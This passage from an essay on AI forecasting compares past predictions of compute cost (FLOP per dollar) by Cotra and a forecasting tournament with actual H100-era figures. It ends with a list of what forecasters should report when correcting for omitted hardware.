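1. Weighting each chip in the data from Epoch AI by spending gives about 7.8 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar for the last quarter of 2024. At 16 bits, that is 4.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s.
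2. Over three years of use, a dollar's worth of chip could do 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP at peak speed.
3. If chips make up half the cost of a running system, the figure falls to 2.3 × 10^18.
4. If programs reach half of peak speed, as Cotra assumed in 2022, it falls to 1.2 × 10^18.
5. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so in Cotra's 2020 dollars it is about 1.5 × 10^18.

The three years and the half share of costs are assumptions, but a rough check gives a similar answer. An H100 rented for an illustrative $2.50 an hour and running at half of peak does about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra expected large companies to get a two- to threefold discount, which would raise this to between 1.4 × 10^18 and 2.1 × 10^18.

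For the tournament, an H100 cost about $28,000 in 2024 and does a little under 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so capacity for a billion operations a second cost about 2.8 cents. In 2021 dollars, the H100 provides 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over one year of use, or 3.9 × 10^18 over three. A processor that was cheaper per operation would raise both figures.

| Forecast | FLOP per dollar predicted | Actual, in similar units | Predicted ÷ actual |
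|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 0.3 |
| Cotra in 2022, for 2025 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 2.6 |
| Tournament in 2022, for 2024 | 7 × 10^17 | 1.3–3.9 × 10^18 | 0.2–0.5 |

Cotra's first forecast was too pessimistic, and her correction went too far. Counting 8-bit operations would double the actual figure and bring it close to the corrected forecast. The tournament's figure was too pessimistic under either assumption about years of use.

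The tournament's error is a rare documented case in which leaving out specialised chips distorted a forecast. In a summary quoted by Hadshar, one team acknowledged that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that didn't cover dedicated AI hardware such as the H100, so some predicted future prices worse than those already available. By the date-shift rule, though, even a 5.5-fold error in the starting price moves the HLMI date by only seven or eight months if g is 1.18, or about three years if g is 0.25.

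The growth rates are harder to test because the result depends on the end date. Between early 2023 and late 2025, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. Cotra's assumed doubling time of 2.5 years would have given a 2.1-fold rise, which is closer than the 1.6-fold rise implied by the tournament's 4.1 years. But until mid-2024, before Blackwell chips arrived, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year, slower than even the tournament's rate.

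The tournament's wider results favour staying close to the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat extrapolation. Few of these questions concerned hardware, and some were easy to extrapolate because little changed. Even so, a forecaster should have a specific reason for departing from a trend, such as a one-off gain that designers can't repeat.

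### What to report

A forecaster who corrects for omitted hardware should report the following, so that others can check the result.

- The original forecast date and the value of g around that date, divided into spending, price-performance and algorithms.
- The hardware unit: number of bits, peak or achieved speed, retail or bulk price, and the year of the dollars.
- The gain for each path beyond what the trend already assumes, with a range, a probability and an earliest date.
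- The share of past growth that came from steps designers can't repeat, and whether the correction moves the date earlier or later.
- The shift in years for both fast and slow growth, and the change in each path's chance of coming first.
- For quantum computing, the two probabilities separately, and the shift if both conditions hold.
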